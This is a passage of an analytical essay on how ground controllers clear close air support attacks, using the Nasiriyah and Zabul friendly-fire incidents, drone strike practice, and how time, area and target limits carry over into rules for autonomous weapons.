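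Marine Corps University lists several other factors. Heavy anti-aircraft fire kept the A-10s high, where the pilots had trouble recognising vehicles. The pilots may have mistaken the red flares for tracer, ammunition that glows in flight. Higher headquarters had forbidden the Marines to put American flags or orange panels on their vehicles, which would have helped pilots identify them. Nobody had planned air support for the attack on the city, so the controllers had to improvise it. In its public summary, the U.S. Air Force mentioned the poor communications and the changed battle plan but not the controller's breach of orders. It wrote that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

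The board was right that obeying the order would have prevented the attack. But a controller with Company C would probably have prevented it too, and orange panels or one more working radio might have as well. The board singled out the factor that involved breaking a rule. That is a natural choice for an inquiry into conduct, but it is less useful for designing a system of control.

The order on Type 3 would have worked because it required approval from the battalion commander, who, unlike the controller, knew where Company C was. The controller checked his belief before clearing the A-10s and again after aborting, but both times he asked an officer who had missed the same radio report he had.

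### The Nasiriyah attack under another type

Marine Corps University defines the types by what people can see. In Type 1, the controller sees both the aircraft and the target. In Type 2, the controller cannot see one of them, or the crew cannot find the target before release. In Type 3, the controller can see neither. Under joint doctrine, Type 3 is instead distinguished by a single clearance that covers several attacks, and a controller who can see neither the aircraft nor the target may use Type 2.

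The controller's clearance at Nasiriyah was Type 3 by either definition, because he could not see the attack and cleared the A-10s for as many runs as they wanted. Judging whether another type would have helped requires considering his inability to see the attack separately from his permission for repeated runs.

The controller could not have used Type 1 control from his position. If he had insisted on it, the strike would not have happened, but Company B would have had no help from the A-10s. A Type 1 controller standing with Company C would have seen that the vehicles were American before the first bomb fell. That protection would have come mostly from seeing the target rather than from watching the aircraft.

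If the controller had used Type 2 control as doctrine defines it, relying on the pilots' reports for the target and saying "cleared hot" on each run, he would still have believed that everyone beyond the canal was Iraqi. He made at least three decisions to let the A-10s attack: the first clearance, the approval to hit the vehicles south of the canal, and the new clearance after the abort. The second decision was close to what a controller does under Type 2, since the pilots had just described a particular group of vehicles to him, and he still got it wrong. Separate clearances would probably have slowed the A-10s, because he was moving through the city with Company B and would have had to answer every call. The delay could have saved some lives, but there is no strong reason to think he would have refused a run.

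The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 rules would have required the supported unit's battle staff to approve the targeting data under Type 3, and also under Type 2 because the pilots were the only source. The controller would have had to contact the battalion in either case. With the radios in that state, he would have faced the same choice between waiting and going ahead without approval.

Marine Corps University concludes that ground forces should be extremely cautious about Type 3, and should not use it at all when they have serious communications problems. This advice is sensible but too narrow, because the broken links were between units on the ground and would have undermined a Type 2 attack in much the same way. The controller's link to the pilots worked well, and both of his aborts got through. As in the Uruzgan attack in the previous section, the power to abort was of little use when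 the controller had not heard the reason to use it.

### The ridge in Zabul

On 9 June 2014, American special forces and Afghan troops searched a valley in Zabul province, in southern Afghanistan, to improve security before an election. In the evening they moved to three places to wait for helicopters. The ground commander and the controller were at one. A smaller group waited in low ground more than a kilometre to the northwest, out of their sight. According to U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), the problems began with this group.

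A B-1B, a large bomber with a crew of four, was circling on a five-mile orbit about 12,000 feet above the ground. The crew had asked to fly lower, but a drone was using that airspace (U.S. Central Command, 2014). The controller gave them the positions of the three friendly groups, but the officer operating the targeting sensor looked at only one because he thought the controller's priority was to search for the enemy.

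At 19:49 the group in the low ground reported that it was under fire. Its leader sent some men up a nearby ridge to shoot back from higher ground. One man's radio had a broken transmit button and another's had a dead battery, so the leader called the second man back and sent up a soldier to act as a link. The leader then took the infrared strobe off his helmet, left it on a pack to mark the low ground as friendly, and climbed up as well. Five Americans and one Afghan were now on the ridge.

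Word of the move went out over the team's own radio, but the people arranging the strike did not share it effectively with one another. When the B-1B's crew searched the area at 19:54, they saw muzzle flashes on top of the ridge, about 150 metres from the group's last reported position. The flashes came from the group's own men. The controller told the crew that friendly troops all had infrared strobes, which are invisible to the naked eye, and that anybody else at that spot was an enemy. He asked whether the crew could see any strobes in their sensor, and the officer operating it said no.

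### A question with only one possible answer

The B-1B's sensor could not have shown the soldiers' strobes. The strobes flash in the near-infrared, at 0.81 to 0.91 microns, and the sensor detects infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. Night-vision goggles can pick up the strobes, but only out to about 7,000 metres. One pilot was checking the ground with hand-held goggles, but the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away, so he was very unlikely to see a strobe.

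Every member of the crew believed that the sensor could detect strobes, as did the controller, other Air Force crews and many ground units. According to U.S. Central Command, the relevant manuals did not mention that the sensor could not detect them.

An observation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The men on the ridge were Americans, but the crew would also have seen no strobes if they had been insurgents, so the crew's answer gave the controller no reason to change his mind. He took it as confirmation that they were insurgents. After the bombs fell, he asked the crew again whether their sensor could pick up strobes, and they said it could.

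| Matter | What the controller and crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle flashes on the ridge | Insurgents were firing | The group's own men were firing |
| Targeting sensor | It could detect infrared strobes | It could not |
| No strobe visible | Nobody on the ridge was friendly | At least one man there had a working strobe on his helmet |
| Nearest friendly troops | 300 metres west of the target | Six men were on the target, and the rest of the group was about 140 metres southeast |

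The last belief came from a mistake in the nine-line brief. The crew's sensor display still showed the group's correct position, southeast of the ridge, and the crew had drawn a 140-metre circle around it to show how far bomb fragments might reach. At 20:07 the crew asked the controller to confirm that friendly troops were 300 metres to the west. He did, and nobody pointed out that this contradicted the earlier position.

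A correct distance would probably have made the commander examine the attack more closely. Nobody declared danger close, although at least one of those involved understood that a target within 300 metres of friendly troops counted as danger close and that the ground commander had to give his initials. That person also thought that 100 metres could be acceptable if the troops lay down or took cover.

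### Four passes to one clearance

The control in use was almost certainly Type 2, although the transcript of the controller's brief records both the type of control and the method of attack as "not heard". The radio calls that followed show that the crew needed clearance for each pass, which rules out Type 3. They did not release on the third pass because they could not reach the controller for clearance, and on the fourth another aircraft relayed the words "cleared hot". Type 1 hardly fits satellite-guided bombs from an aircraft on a five-mile orbit at night.

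The crew prepared the first pass as bomb on coordinate, then realised that the controller wanted bomb on target. On the second pass, the sensor operator entered a wrong figure for the separation between the two bombs, and the aircraft's system would not assign them to the target. The crew then received approval to switch back to bomb on coordinate, which required them to type in the target's position by hand. The controller missed at least 12 of their calls during this period.

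The crew also mistyped one of the coordinates. The other aircraft relayed their readback, including the wrong figure, to the controller, who did not notice the error until investigators showed him. It moved one bomb by only eight metres, so it made no difference to the outcome. But readback should catch this kind of error, and he might also have missed a larger one.

Both bombs landed at 20:21, about 20 minutes after the brief. The controller had restricted the crew to a heading that took the bombs straight over the rest of the group. The group had reported "effective fire", meaning fire accurate enough to endanger it, and U.S. Central Command concluded that this phrase had created a sense of urgency. By the time the bombs fell, it was no longer clear that anyone was shooting at the group. According to U.S. Central Command, one interviewee thought all the enemy fire might have come from a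 single fighter moving around.

The investigators criticised nearly everyone involved. The controller had not independently checked the target or the friendly positions. He had identified the target using an intermittent video feed from the bomber, so he was checking the crew's work against the crew's own sensor. The ground commander had focused too much on talking to higher headquarters. The team had hardly used its second qualified controller. The force had not held a full rehearsal, and this was the controller's first mission with the team. PBS reported that the investigators concluded the people carrying out the mission had "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals".

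They did not ask whether a B-1B was the right aircraft. Defence experts told The Washington Times (2014) that a strategic bomber was badly suited to close air support, partly because it had to fly such a wide orbit. An aircraft able to circle closer might have brought the strobes within range of its pilot's goggles. That December, the general in charge of Army special operations decided not to relieve the team's leader or its sergeant, and neither faced disciplinary action (The Washington Times, 2014).

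### The ridge under another type

Type 1 would have required the controller to see the ridge himself, which he could not do from his position. Insisting on Type 1 would have stopped the attack, as it would have at Nasiriyah, but it would also have left a group under fire without air support. A controller beside the group in the low ground could have watched six men climb. He would not have needed Type 1, because he could have told the crew under any type that friendly troops were on the ridge.

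Under Type 3 control, the crew would have announced that they were commencing the engagement and bombed the same target when they were ready, probably on the third pass and a few minutes earlier.

The most careful use of Type 2 might have made a difference. The controller had real-time targeting data, but the sensor supplying it could not tell friend from enemy. While the crew struggled with their equipment, he could have asked the group's leader whether any of the leader's men were on high ground to the northwest. Anyone who had heard about the climb could have mentioned it. The three failed passes gave them about 20 minutes, far more than most close air support attacks allow, but nobody used the time to ask a new question.

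Neither method of attack offered much protection either. The controller at first wanted the crew to find the target themselves, and they found it and could see men firing from the ridge. An observer closer to the ground might have recognised American uniforms or weapons, but on a sensor eight kilometres away the six men could not be told apart from other men with rifles.

### When more clearances catch more mistakes

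Suppose a controller has a 30 percent chance of catching a mistaken target each time a crew asks for clearance, and the crew makes four runs. If the four checks were independent, the controller would have a 76 percent chance of catching the mistake at least once, because the chance of missing it all four times is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. If every check relied on the same information, the controller would reach the same answer each time, and the chance of catching the mistake would stay at 30 percent however many runs the crew made.

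Real cases fall between the two extremes. If the situation changes between runs, as in the earlier example of civilians walking into the staging area, each clearance gives the controller a new chance to react. In both of these friendly-fire strikes, however, the controllers' beliefs were false before the first run. The Marines had already crossed the canal, and most of the men were on the ridge. The controllers needed information from another source, and the type of control does not supply it.

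A single call to the battalion commander at Nasiriyah, or to anyone in the group in the low ground in Zabul, would have helped more than any number of calls to the pilots.

### Misidentification and the missing accident rates

CNA found that the same sort of error, misidentification, caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by U.S. forces in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers in an area with daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight, thinking he was a combatant. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

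CNA uses these findings to argue that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the danger to civilians. The examples support that claim, since a person did approve each shot, but they don't show how much worse things would have been without that approval. Inquiries normally begin with a strike that went wrong. When a controller withholds clearance because something looks odd, there is usually nothing to investigate, so the errors that per-attack clearance prevents are much harder to count than the ones it misses. Similarly, Nasiriyah and Zabul show that Type 2 and Type 3 attacks can both kill friendly troops, but two failures can't show how often either type succeeds.

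CNA's figure also covers the whole American campaign, including ground troops who needed no controller, so the share for close air support alone could be higher or lower than half. The figure is broken down by cause of casualty, so it cannot show whether misidentification is more common under one type of control than another.

To compare the risk of friendly fire under each type of control, a researcher would need the number of mistaken strikes and the total number of attacks for each. Counting accidents alone would be misleading. Suppose controllers directed 9,000 attacks under Type 2, three of them mistaken, and 1,000 under Type 3, one of them mistaken. Type 2 would have three times as many accidents, but its rate would be one in 3,000, against one in 1,000 for Type 3. Public figures on how often controllers use each type are too rough for this calculation, and neither the Nasiriyah findings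 nor the Zabul report contains accident rates by type.

Even reliable accident rates for each type would be hard to compare, because commanders choose the type to suit the conditions. Controllers may use Type 2 more often at night or when troops are under fire, when any attack is more dangerous, and Type 3 more often against vehicles in open country far from friendly troops. Type 3 could then have the lower accident rate without being the safer procedure. A fair comparison would have to match attacks by distance from friendly troops, visibility, weapon and source of the target data. The source of the data would matter a great deal, since in both strikes the controller's picture of the target came mainly from the attacking aircraft.

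## Controllers, uncrewed aircraft and munitions that find their own targets

Controllers already clear attacks by aircraft with nobody on board. In their 2014 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the crews of uncrewed aircraft to follow much the same close air support procedures as other crews, except where the absence of a pilot on board matters, for example because a drone cannot see and avoid other aircraft. The pilot may be at a console on another continent, but still reads back the coordinates, takes part in correlation and decides whether to release the weapon. The types of control need no new rules for this, because they divide the work between a controller and a crew, and a drone still has a crew. They become harder to apply when software does part of the crew's work, or when the person launching the weapon is an infantry soldier with no controller to talk to.

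### Remote crews

Armed drones fly at 60 to 250 knots, too slowly to begin attacks from the start points that jets normally use. At 100 knots, the nine-mile run in the earlier examples would take more than five minutes instead of 72 seconds. Remote crews therefore generally keep the drone circling five to eight kilometres from the target, where they can keep the target in view and attack quickly. If the controller restricts the attack heading, they can fly a figure of eight or a racetrack instead.

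Type 1 control probably adds little with drones. Even a controller who managed to spot a small aircraft circling several kilometres away would learn little from the direction it was pointing, because some drones can fire Hellfire missiles well to one side of the nose. Type 2 is the more natural choice, with the controller checking the target by sight, through another observer or on a video feed.

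The remote crew may take the usual nine-line brief or a shorter five-line one that the Joint Chiefs designed for helicopters, which starts from the position of friendly troops. In the Joint Chiefs' helicopter example, the controller announces Type 2 control and a bomb-on-target attack, says that an infrared strobe marks the controller's position, and gives the target as an armed pickup truck 200 metres to the northwest. Before the controller says "cleared hot", the crew report that they can see both the friendly position and the truck.

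That check works only if the crew's equipment can detect the strobe. Some drones carry low-light cameras that work in the same part of the spectrum as night-vision goggles, so their crews could have looked for the strobes that the B-1B's sensor could not detect in Zabul. Some drones can also relay radio calls between ground units in cities or mountains, which might have let the battalion at Nasiriyah tell its controller that Marines had crossed the canal.

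A remote crew depends on two links, one to the controller and one to its aircraft. Losing the link to the controller affects the crew as it would a crew on board. If the link to the aircraft fails, the crew can no longer release weapons, and the drone follows a route planned in advance for a lost link. This failure stops the attack only because a person has to send the release command. If software on the aircraft could decide to release, engineers would have to design it to stop the attack when the link failed.

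### A crewed aircraft outside the three types

The AC-130 gunship usually does not need a controller, Type 1, 2 or 3 control, or a call of "cleared hot" or "cleared to engage", according to the Joint Chiefs. Instead, a unit on the ground sends a call for fire, giving its own position, the target's position and description, and any restrictions. This call clears the crew to fire, unless the target is danger close. If the unit wants to decide when the crew fires, it adds "at my command", and the crew reports that it is ready and waits.

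The Joint Chiefs justify this by citing the gunship's accurate fire, its sensors and its crew's knowledge of the situation on the ground. The crew normally find the friendly position first, and they stay in radio contact with the troops throughout the firing. An attack without a type number can therefore still be under close human control. The gunship's procedure is also closer to how infantry call for mortar fire than to how they call for a jet, and armies now have to decide which procedure an attack drone should follow.

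### Digital briefs and a missile that searches

From 2010, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to shorten the exchange between controller and crew through its Persistent Close Air Support programme. A controller with a tablet and a crew with a matching display would see the same information and choose the target and weapon together. DARPA wanted a weapon to arrive within six minutes of the request, down from as much as an hour. It first planned to use an A-10 that could fly without a pilot, but tested the equipment on crewed aircraft instead. In a 2015 exercise, a missile from a Marine Corps Osprey hit its target a little over four minutes after the request.

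General Atomics later demonstrated something similar on its Gray Eagle drone. *Joint Terminal Attack Controller for Gray Eagle ER Unmanned Aircraft* (Macey, 2021) describes how a controller steered the drone's camera from a tablet and sent a digital nine-line brief by pressing a few buttons. The drone changed its route to get the view the controller wanted, without a command from its operator. The company paid for the demonstration and says the system reduces errors, but Macey gives no figures.

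Digital briefs would prevent some mistakes. The B-1B crew in Zabul could not have mistyped a coordinate that arrived as data. But the controller there also confirmed a wrong position for the friendly troops, and sending it by tablet would not have corrected it. The more useful change in the Gray Eagle test may be that the controller could point the camera instead of relying on what the crew chose to look at.

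Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, went further by moving the search into the weapon. Its designers expected a few jets to face a large column of tanks, so they gave each missile a small radar and software that compares what the radar detects with the signature of an armoured vehicle. The crew could limit the search to a set area, and a missile that found no target there would destroy itself. A pilot who fired several missiles into such an area set limits much like those of a Type 3 clearance, a boundary and a class of target, but software picked out the targets within those limits, which the crew would do under Type 3.

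The Royal Air Force added a laser seeker to the missile in 2008 for use in Afghanistan, so that a person could mark the exact vehicle to hit. The usual explanation is that the rules of engagement there required a person to keep control of the weapon's aim. Insurgents also drove pickup trucks and motorcycles on roads full of civilian traffic, and a radar built to pick out tanks could not distinguish their vehicles from civilian ones. The same missile with the same search limits was acceptable against a tank column but unsuitable on an Afghan road, which suggests that the value of the limits depended on how well the radar could distinguish targets from whatever else was in the area.

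### Attack drones in infantry units

Loitering munitions circle until their operator finds a target, then dive on it. This returns the choice of target to a person but usually leaves out the controller. The Switchblade, which soldiers launch from a tube, entered American service in 2012 as the first weapon of this kind. Its operator can abort or redirect it after it has locked on to a target, according to FighterSweep's *This new technology may be the future of close air support* (2019). Aborting or redirecting an ordinary missile after lock-on is a last resort.

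Infantry units now also have first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. The U.S. Marine Corps had none in October 2025 and had fielded 3,500 by the following spring, according to Defense News' *Marine Corps fields 3,500 first-person view attack drones*. The Corps says they have a range of up to 20 kilometres, compared with one or two for the weapons squads and platoons had before, and cost under $5,000 a strike. A squad can thus attack well beyond what it can see, which used to require artillery or aircraft.

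The Marine Corps had no approved training for using drones to kill when its first attack drone arrived. *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* (2025), its order on that drone, allowed live strikes only case by case, with a waiver. Three months later, *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) set out who may use attack drones. Marines of any speciality can become operators after 20 hours on a simulator, a ten-day basic course and a 15-day attack course. Sergeants and above can take a two-day course in planning drone attacks and coordinating them with the unit's other fires and movement.

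Neither Marine Corps order mentions controllers or types of control, or indicates that an operator must hear "cleared hot" or "cleared to engage" before a drone dives on a target. The orders refer units to a separate pamphlet on employing attack drones, which the Marine Corps keeps on an internal site, so any rule about clearance near friendly troops is not public.

Whether close air support rules apply to an attack drone may depend on whether it counts as an aircraft or as one of the unit's own weapons. A Marine sergeant quoted by the U.S. Marine Corps in 2026 called the drones an "organic fires asset", meaning that they belong to the squad as a mortar belongs to its battalion. Mortar crews don't need a joint terminal attack controller to fire. Yet a small aircraft attacking an enemy 300 metres in front of a squad, while the squad moves and other weapons fire, fits the definition of close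 air support almost word for word. If armies applied close air support rules to it, few of their soldiers could clear the attack. Under NATO's standard for controllers, *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), even a trained forward observer is not qualified to perform terminal attack control.

*Marine Corps Loitering Munitions*, by the Marine professional publications The Connecting File and War Quants, calls these weapons "hip-pocket close air support". It recommends that authority to strike move between small units and the battalion as the mission changes, and suggests that controllers could find new roles. It also calls for a munition that kills its target 90 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent in Ukraine. If each attempt is independent, a 20 percent weapon needs five attempts per kill on average and a 90 percent weapon just over one. The less reliable weapon would therefore use more munitions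 and, if each attack were cleared separately, need about 4.5 times as many clearances.

### Who approves a drone strike in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the most evidence, and practice there varies. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes units in which the operator of a reconnaissance drone reports a target to a duty officer, who then orders a different pilot to attack it. This resembles Type 2 control in that someone other than the attacker approves each strike. But the article calls this arrangement the exception and says it breaks down when the fighting speeds up or an unplanned target appears. Army Recognition, a trade publication, describes teams in Ukraine that strike without waiting for approval from higher command, and reports that this experience is shaping Marine training.

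The Cove's article warns against leaving the decision to the pilot. It cites United Nations findings that drone pilots hit people on bicycles, in buses and in ambulances, and reports that some Russian pilots attacked whatever target they could find when their drones' batteries were running low. The pilots could see their victims, so these cases count against the idea that seeing the target is a sufficient safeguard. They are weaker evidence for requiring a second person's approval, because the United Nations thought some of the attacks might have been deliberate, and an officer who wanted civilians attacked would have approved them.

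The Cove recommends that Western armies place the drone pilot under a qualified observer or controller, who would identify the target and authorise each attack. For well-defined targets, it suggests a faster alternative in which a qualified person gives the pilot a grid reference and a target description before launch, and the pilot needs new approval to attack anything else. That is close to a Type 3 clearance with a single target in the set, though The Cove does not use the type numbers. A reader commented on the article that making pilots depend on reconnaissance teams does not work, and that shared video already lets commanders exercise control. The objection is partly reasonable if a commander is watching the right feed at the right moment, but an officer with twenty feeds would face the same problem as the supervisor of several munitions described earlier.

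Software is also taking over the last part of the flight. The Cove reports that on some drones, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone into it, and that some drones continue to the target even if the link is cut. With those drones, an abort can work only before the link fails, however much flight time remains. Ukraine's digital ministry confirmed in May 2025 that drones launched from larger carrier drones had found, selected and attacked their own targets in combat. These are autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The article does not report who approved the launches, or how close to Ukrainian troops the drones could search.

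### Uncrewed aircraft flying with fighters

The U.S. Air Force is developing larger uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aircraft would soon make their first appearance in a large exercise, Emerald Flag. In 2022 Air Force generals said that a human would make the final decision on lethal force for the foreseeable future, as TWZ reported in *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*. Their statement leaves open whether that human would be a pilot in a nearby fighter or a controller with the troops below.

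Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines a mission against air defences in which Australian F-35s fly with uncrewed Ghost Bats. The Ghost Bats suggest a new formation when a threat appears. The human mission commander lets them make small manoeuvres by themselves but decides separately on each use of force. The three types of control do not describe this combination because they concern only the release of weapons. The scenario has no friendly troops on the ground. In a battle like the one at Nasiriyah, the mission commander would know no more than the A-10 pilots did about who was beyond the canal.

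Some officers would give the machine more freedom. In *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis for the U.S. Army's staff college, Hetherington (2021) compared four kinds of autonomous uncrewed aircraft and saw uses for all of them. Hetherington recommends that the United States prioritize fully autonomous munitions and aircraft that act under a supervisor who can step in. The thesis deals mainly with large-scale war against a power such as China, where commanders might lose contact with their aircraft, rather than with attacks beside friendly infantry.

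### Fewer controllers, more drone operators

While armies hand out attack drones, the U.S. Air Force is cutting the workforce that supplies many of its controllers. In 2023 it planned to shrink its tactical air control parties, the teams that direct air support for ground units, from about 3,700 posts to 2,130, which it called a 44 percent cut. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Guard Cuts Tactical Air Control Units, Adds Cyber Operators*, about 80 percent of the posts were filled at the time, and the Air Force intended to cut the empty ones first. If 3,700 was the number of posts, about 2,960 people held them, and the plan would remove about 830 people, or 28 percent.

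Air Force leaders expect close air support to matter less in a war with China and are also retiring the A-10. The Air National Guard is to lose half of its tactical air control party mission and half of a separate radar and battle management mission. These figures do not measure the total number of American controllers, because not everyone in a control party is a qualified controller and the other services train their own.

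The new posts are for people who operate drones or advise on them. The U.S. Army was training about 30 soldiers as tactical drone specialists at the time of *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026). *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Army has also created robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems. An adviser who knows what a drone's software tends to confuse could fill a gap left by the Patriot operators' training. But advising a commander on how to use a weapon is different from clearing an attack, which requires a controller to know where the friendly troops are at that moment.

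If armies put every drone pilot under an observer or controller, as The Cove advises, they would need many more people qualified to approve attacks. Marine planners have discussed giving loitering munitions to mortar sections and fire support teams. The Connecting File and War Quants ask whether those teams could take on another main task and still provide their existing fire support at the decisive moment.

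## Limits on time, area and target in rules for autonomous weapons

A Type 3 clearance can limit an attack to a ten-minute window, the north bank of a river and a particular company of vehicles. Most rules that governments, lawyers and researchers have written or proposed for autonomous weapons contain limits of the same kind. Controllers set these limits mainly to protect friendly troops, while most of the rules for autonomous weapons are meant to protect civilians and make sure that a person is accountable for what the software attacks.

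### The Pentagon's directive

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that sets no minimum level.

The passage of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 closest to Type 3 control concerns testing. Developers must show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe, and the Department added the area in 2023.

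Suppose the unit in the river example sends munitions instead of Harriers to search the north bank for armoured vehicles from minute 45 to minute 55. A munition still searching at minute 55 must stop or ask for instructions, just as the Harrier pilots had to stop. But the directive only requires the weapon to stay within the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a six-hour search of a whole valley can order one. A controller using Type 3 also chooses the length of the window, but has to state it over the radio to a crew who repeat it and may object.

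The Department treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include homing munitions that find their target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view.

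If the reconnaissance team has just confirmed the position of the enemy company, munitions sent against that company may count as semi-autonomous, even though software decides which vehicle each one hits. The same munitions sent to look for any armoured vehicles on the north bank would be autonomous. The difference is whether somebody knew that a particular group of vehicles was there, which Type 3 correlation also establishes. This matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons do not. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

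The directive does not require operators to supervise every autonomous weapon. It has a separate class for weapons that let operators intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. For any system that uses AI, the Department's ethical principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

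### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has argued for stricter limits on autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin et al., 2020), which it published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the practical means of control into three groups.

Some measures restrict the weapon itself by limiting its task, the type of target, how long and where it operates and the effects it can have, and by providing for deactivation. Others concern the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out while it operates. The rest let the user supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues recommended combining measures to suit the circumstances. A torpedo defence on a ship in the open sea, for instance, might need less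 supervision than a munition searching a road.

The ICRC's formal position, adopted in May 2021, is that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the type of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. It would also restrict the situations of use, for example to places without civilians, and require effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.

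The ICRC prefers target types that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A munition with a stored picture of the bus could still recognise it correctly after it had stopped being a lawful target.

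This limit would probably exclude as targets the trucks that Brady's crew found in the fight against Islamic State and the vehicles in Uruzgan, because they were not military by nature. A machine gun is a weapon, so a munition that recognised the gun in the tree line might comply even if it killed the gunner, as long as detecting the gunner did not trigger the attack. The limit would not have protected Company C at Nasiriyah, because its armoured vehicles were military by nature and a munition searching for such vehicles north of the canal would have found them.

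### How far a shorter search helps

A time limit helps reduce how many wrong objects a weapon can encounter. A munition flying at 100 knots travels about 31 kilometres in ten minutes. If it searches a strip one kilometre wide, it covers about 31 square kilometres.

If an autonomous weapon's software wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in fifty as a target, the chance that the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of civilian vehicles it passes. This assumes that the software's errors are independent and that the weapon meets no real target on the way.

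| Search time | Area covered | Chance with 1 civilian vehicle per 10 km² | Chance with 5 civilian vehicles per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 31 km² | 6 percent | 96 percent |
| 5 minutes | 15 km² | 3 percent | 79 percent |
| 1 minute | 3 km² | Under 1 percent | 27 percent |

Halving the search halves the risk in empty country but reduces it much less on busy roads. The figures are illustrative, and real errors would probably cluster, since software that mistakes one model of lorry for an armoured vehicle may repeat the mistake every time. Still, the comparison supports the ICRC's separate limit on situations of use, because limits on time and area do not make up for the presence of civilians. Brimstone's history in Afghanistan also fits this.

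Under Type 3 control, the supported commander must weigh the risk to civilians before anyone gives a clearance, although they need not be absent. A rule for autonomous weapons that copied the time window and area boundary but left out that assessment would lose much of the protection for civilians.

### The draft from the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 states that have ratified the treaty can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) tried to agree on elements for a possible instrument on what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

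The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, contains the limits most like those of Type 3. It says states should make sure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One way is to limit the scale of the operation, meaning the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and make sure it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.

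Under the provision on stopping the weapon, states should ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. This is weaker than it looks, because a munition that nobody could contact after launch would comply if it destroyed itself after ten minutes. Under Type 3 control, any time limit is in addition to the controller's power to abort.

The GGE on LAWS draft would also class a weapon under Type 3 limits as autonomous, because it counts a system as autonomous even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The munitions sent against the confirmed company by the river might therefore be semi-autonomous under US policy but autonomous under the draft.

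### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari compares this wording with earlier drafts, which required the components to be "functionally integrated". A launcher is functionally integrated with its missile, while a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not, because the battery can fire without it. The looser wording makes it less clear where the weapon ends. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack,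 and the combination can change each time. Components might count as part of the system merely because they could contribute to an attack.

One close air support attack may use a scout's laser, a drone's camera and a controller's tablet. If software linked them and a munition chose its own target, lawyers might have to decide whether the tablet was part of the weapon and needed the legal review given to new weapons. Type 3 control avoids this question because doctrine assigns duties to people rather than equipment.

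The limits on use changed repeatedly before adoption. By July they no longer included the restriction to military objectives, and the ICRC asked states to restore it, along with a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC otherwise endorsed the July list of measures for human judgement and control and urged states to keep its level of detail.

On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained another revision, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had dropped a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other matters, because some delegations objected to its treaty-like "shall" and others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted losing it. The chair described one of the remaining measures as essentially the wording of the group's 2023 report,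 with clarification added. In 2023 the group had agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. Limits on time and area therefore probably survived in some form, though delegations were still negotiating the paragraphs on human control that evening.

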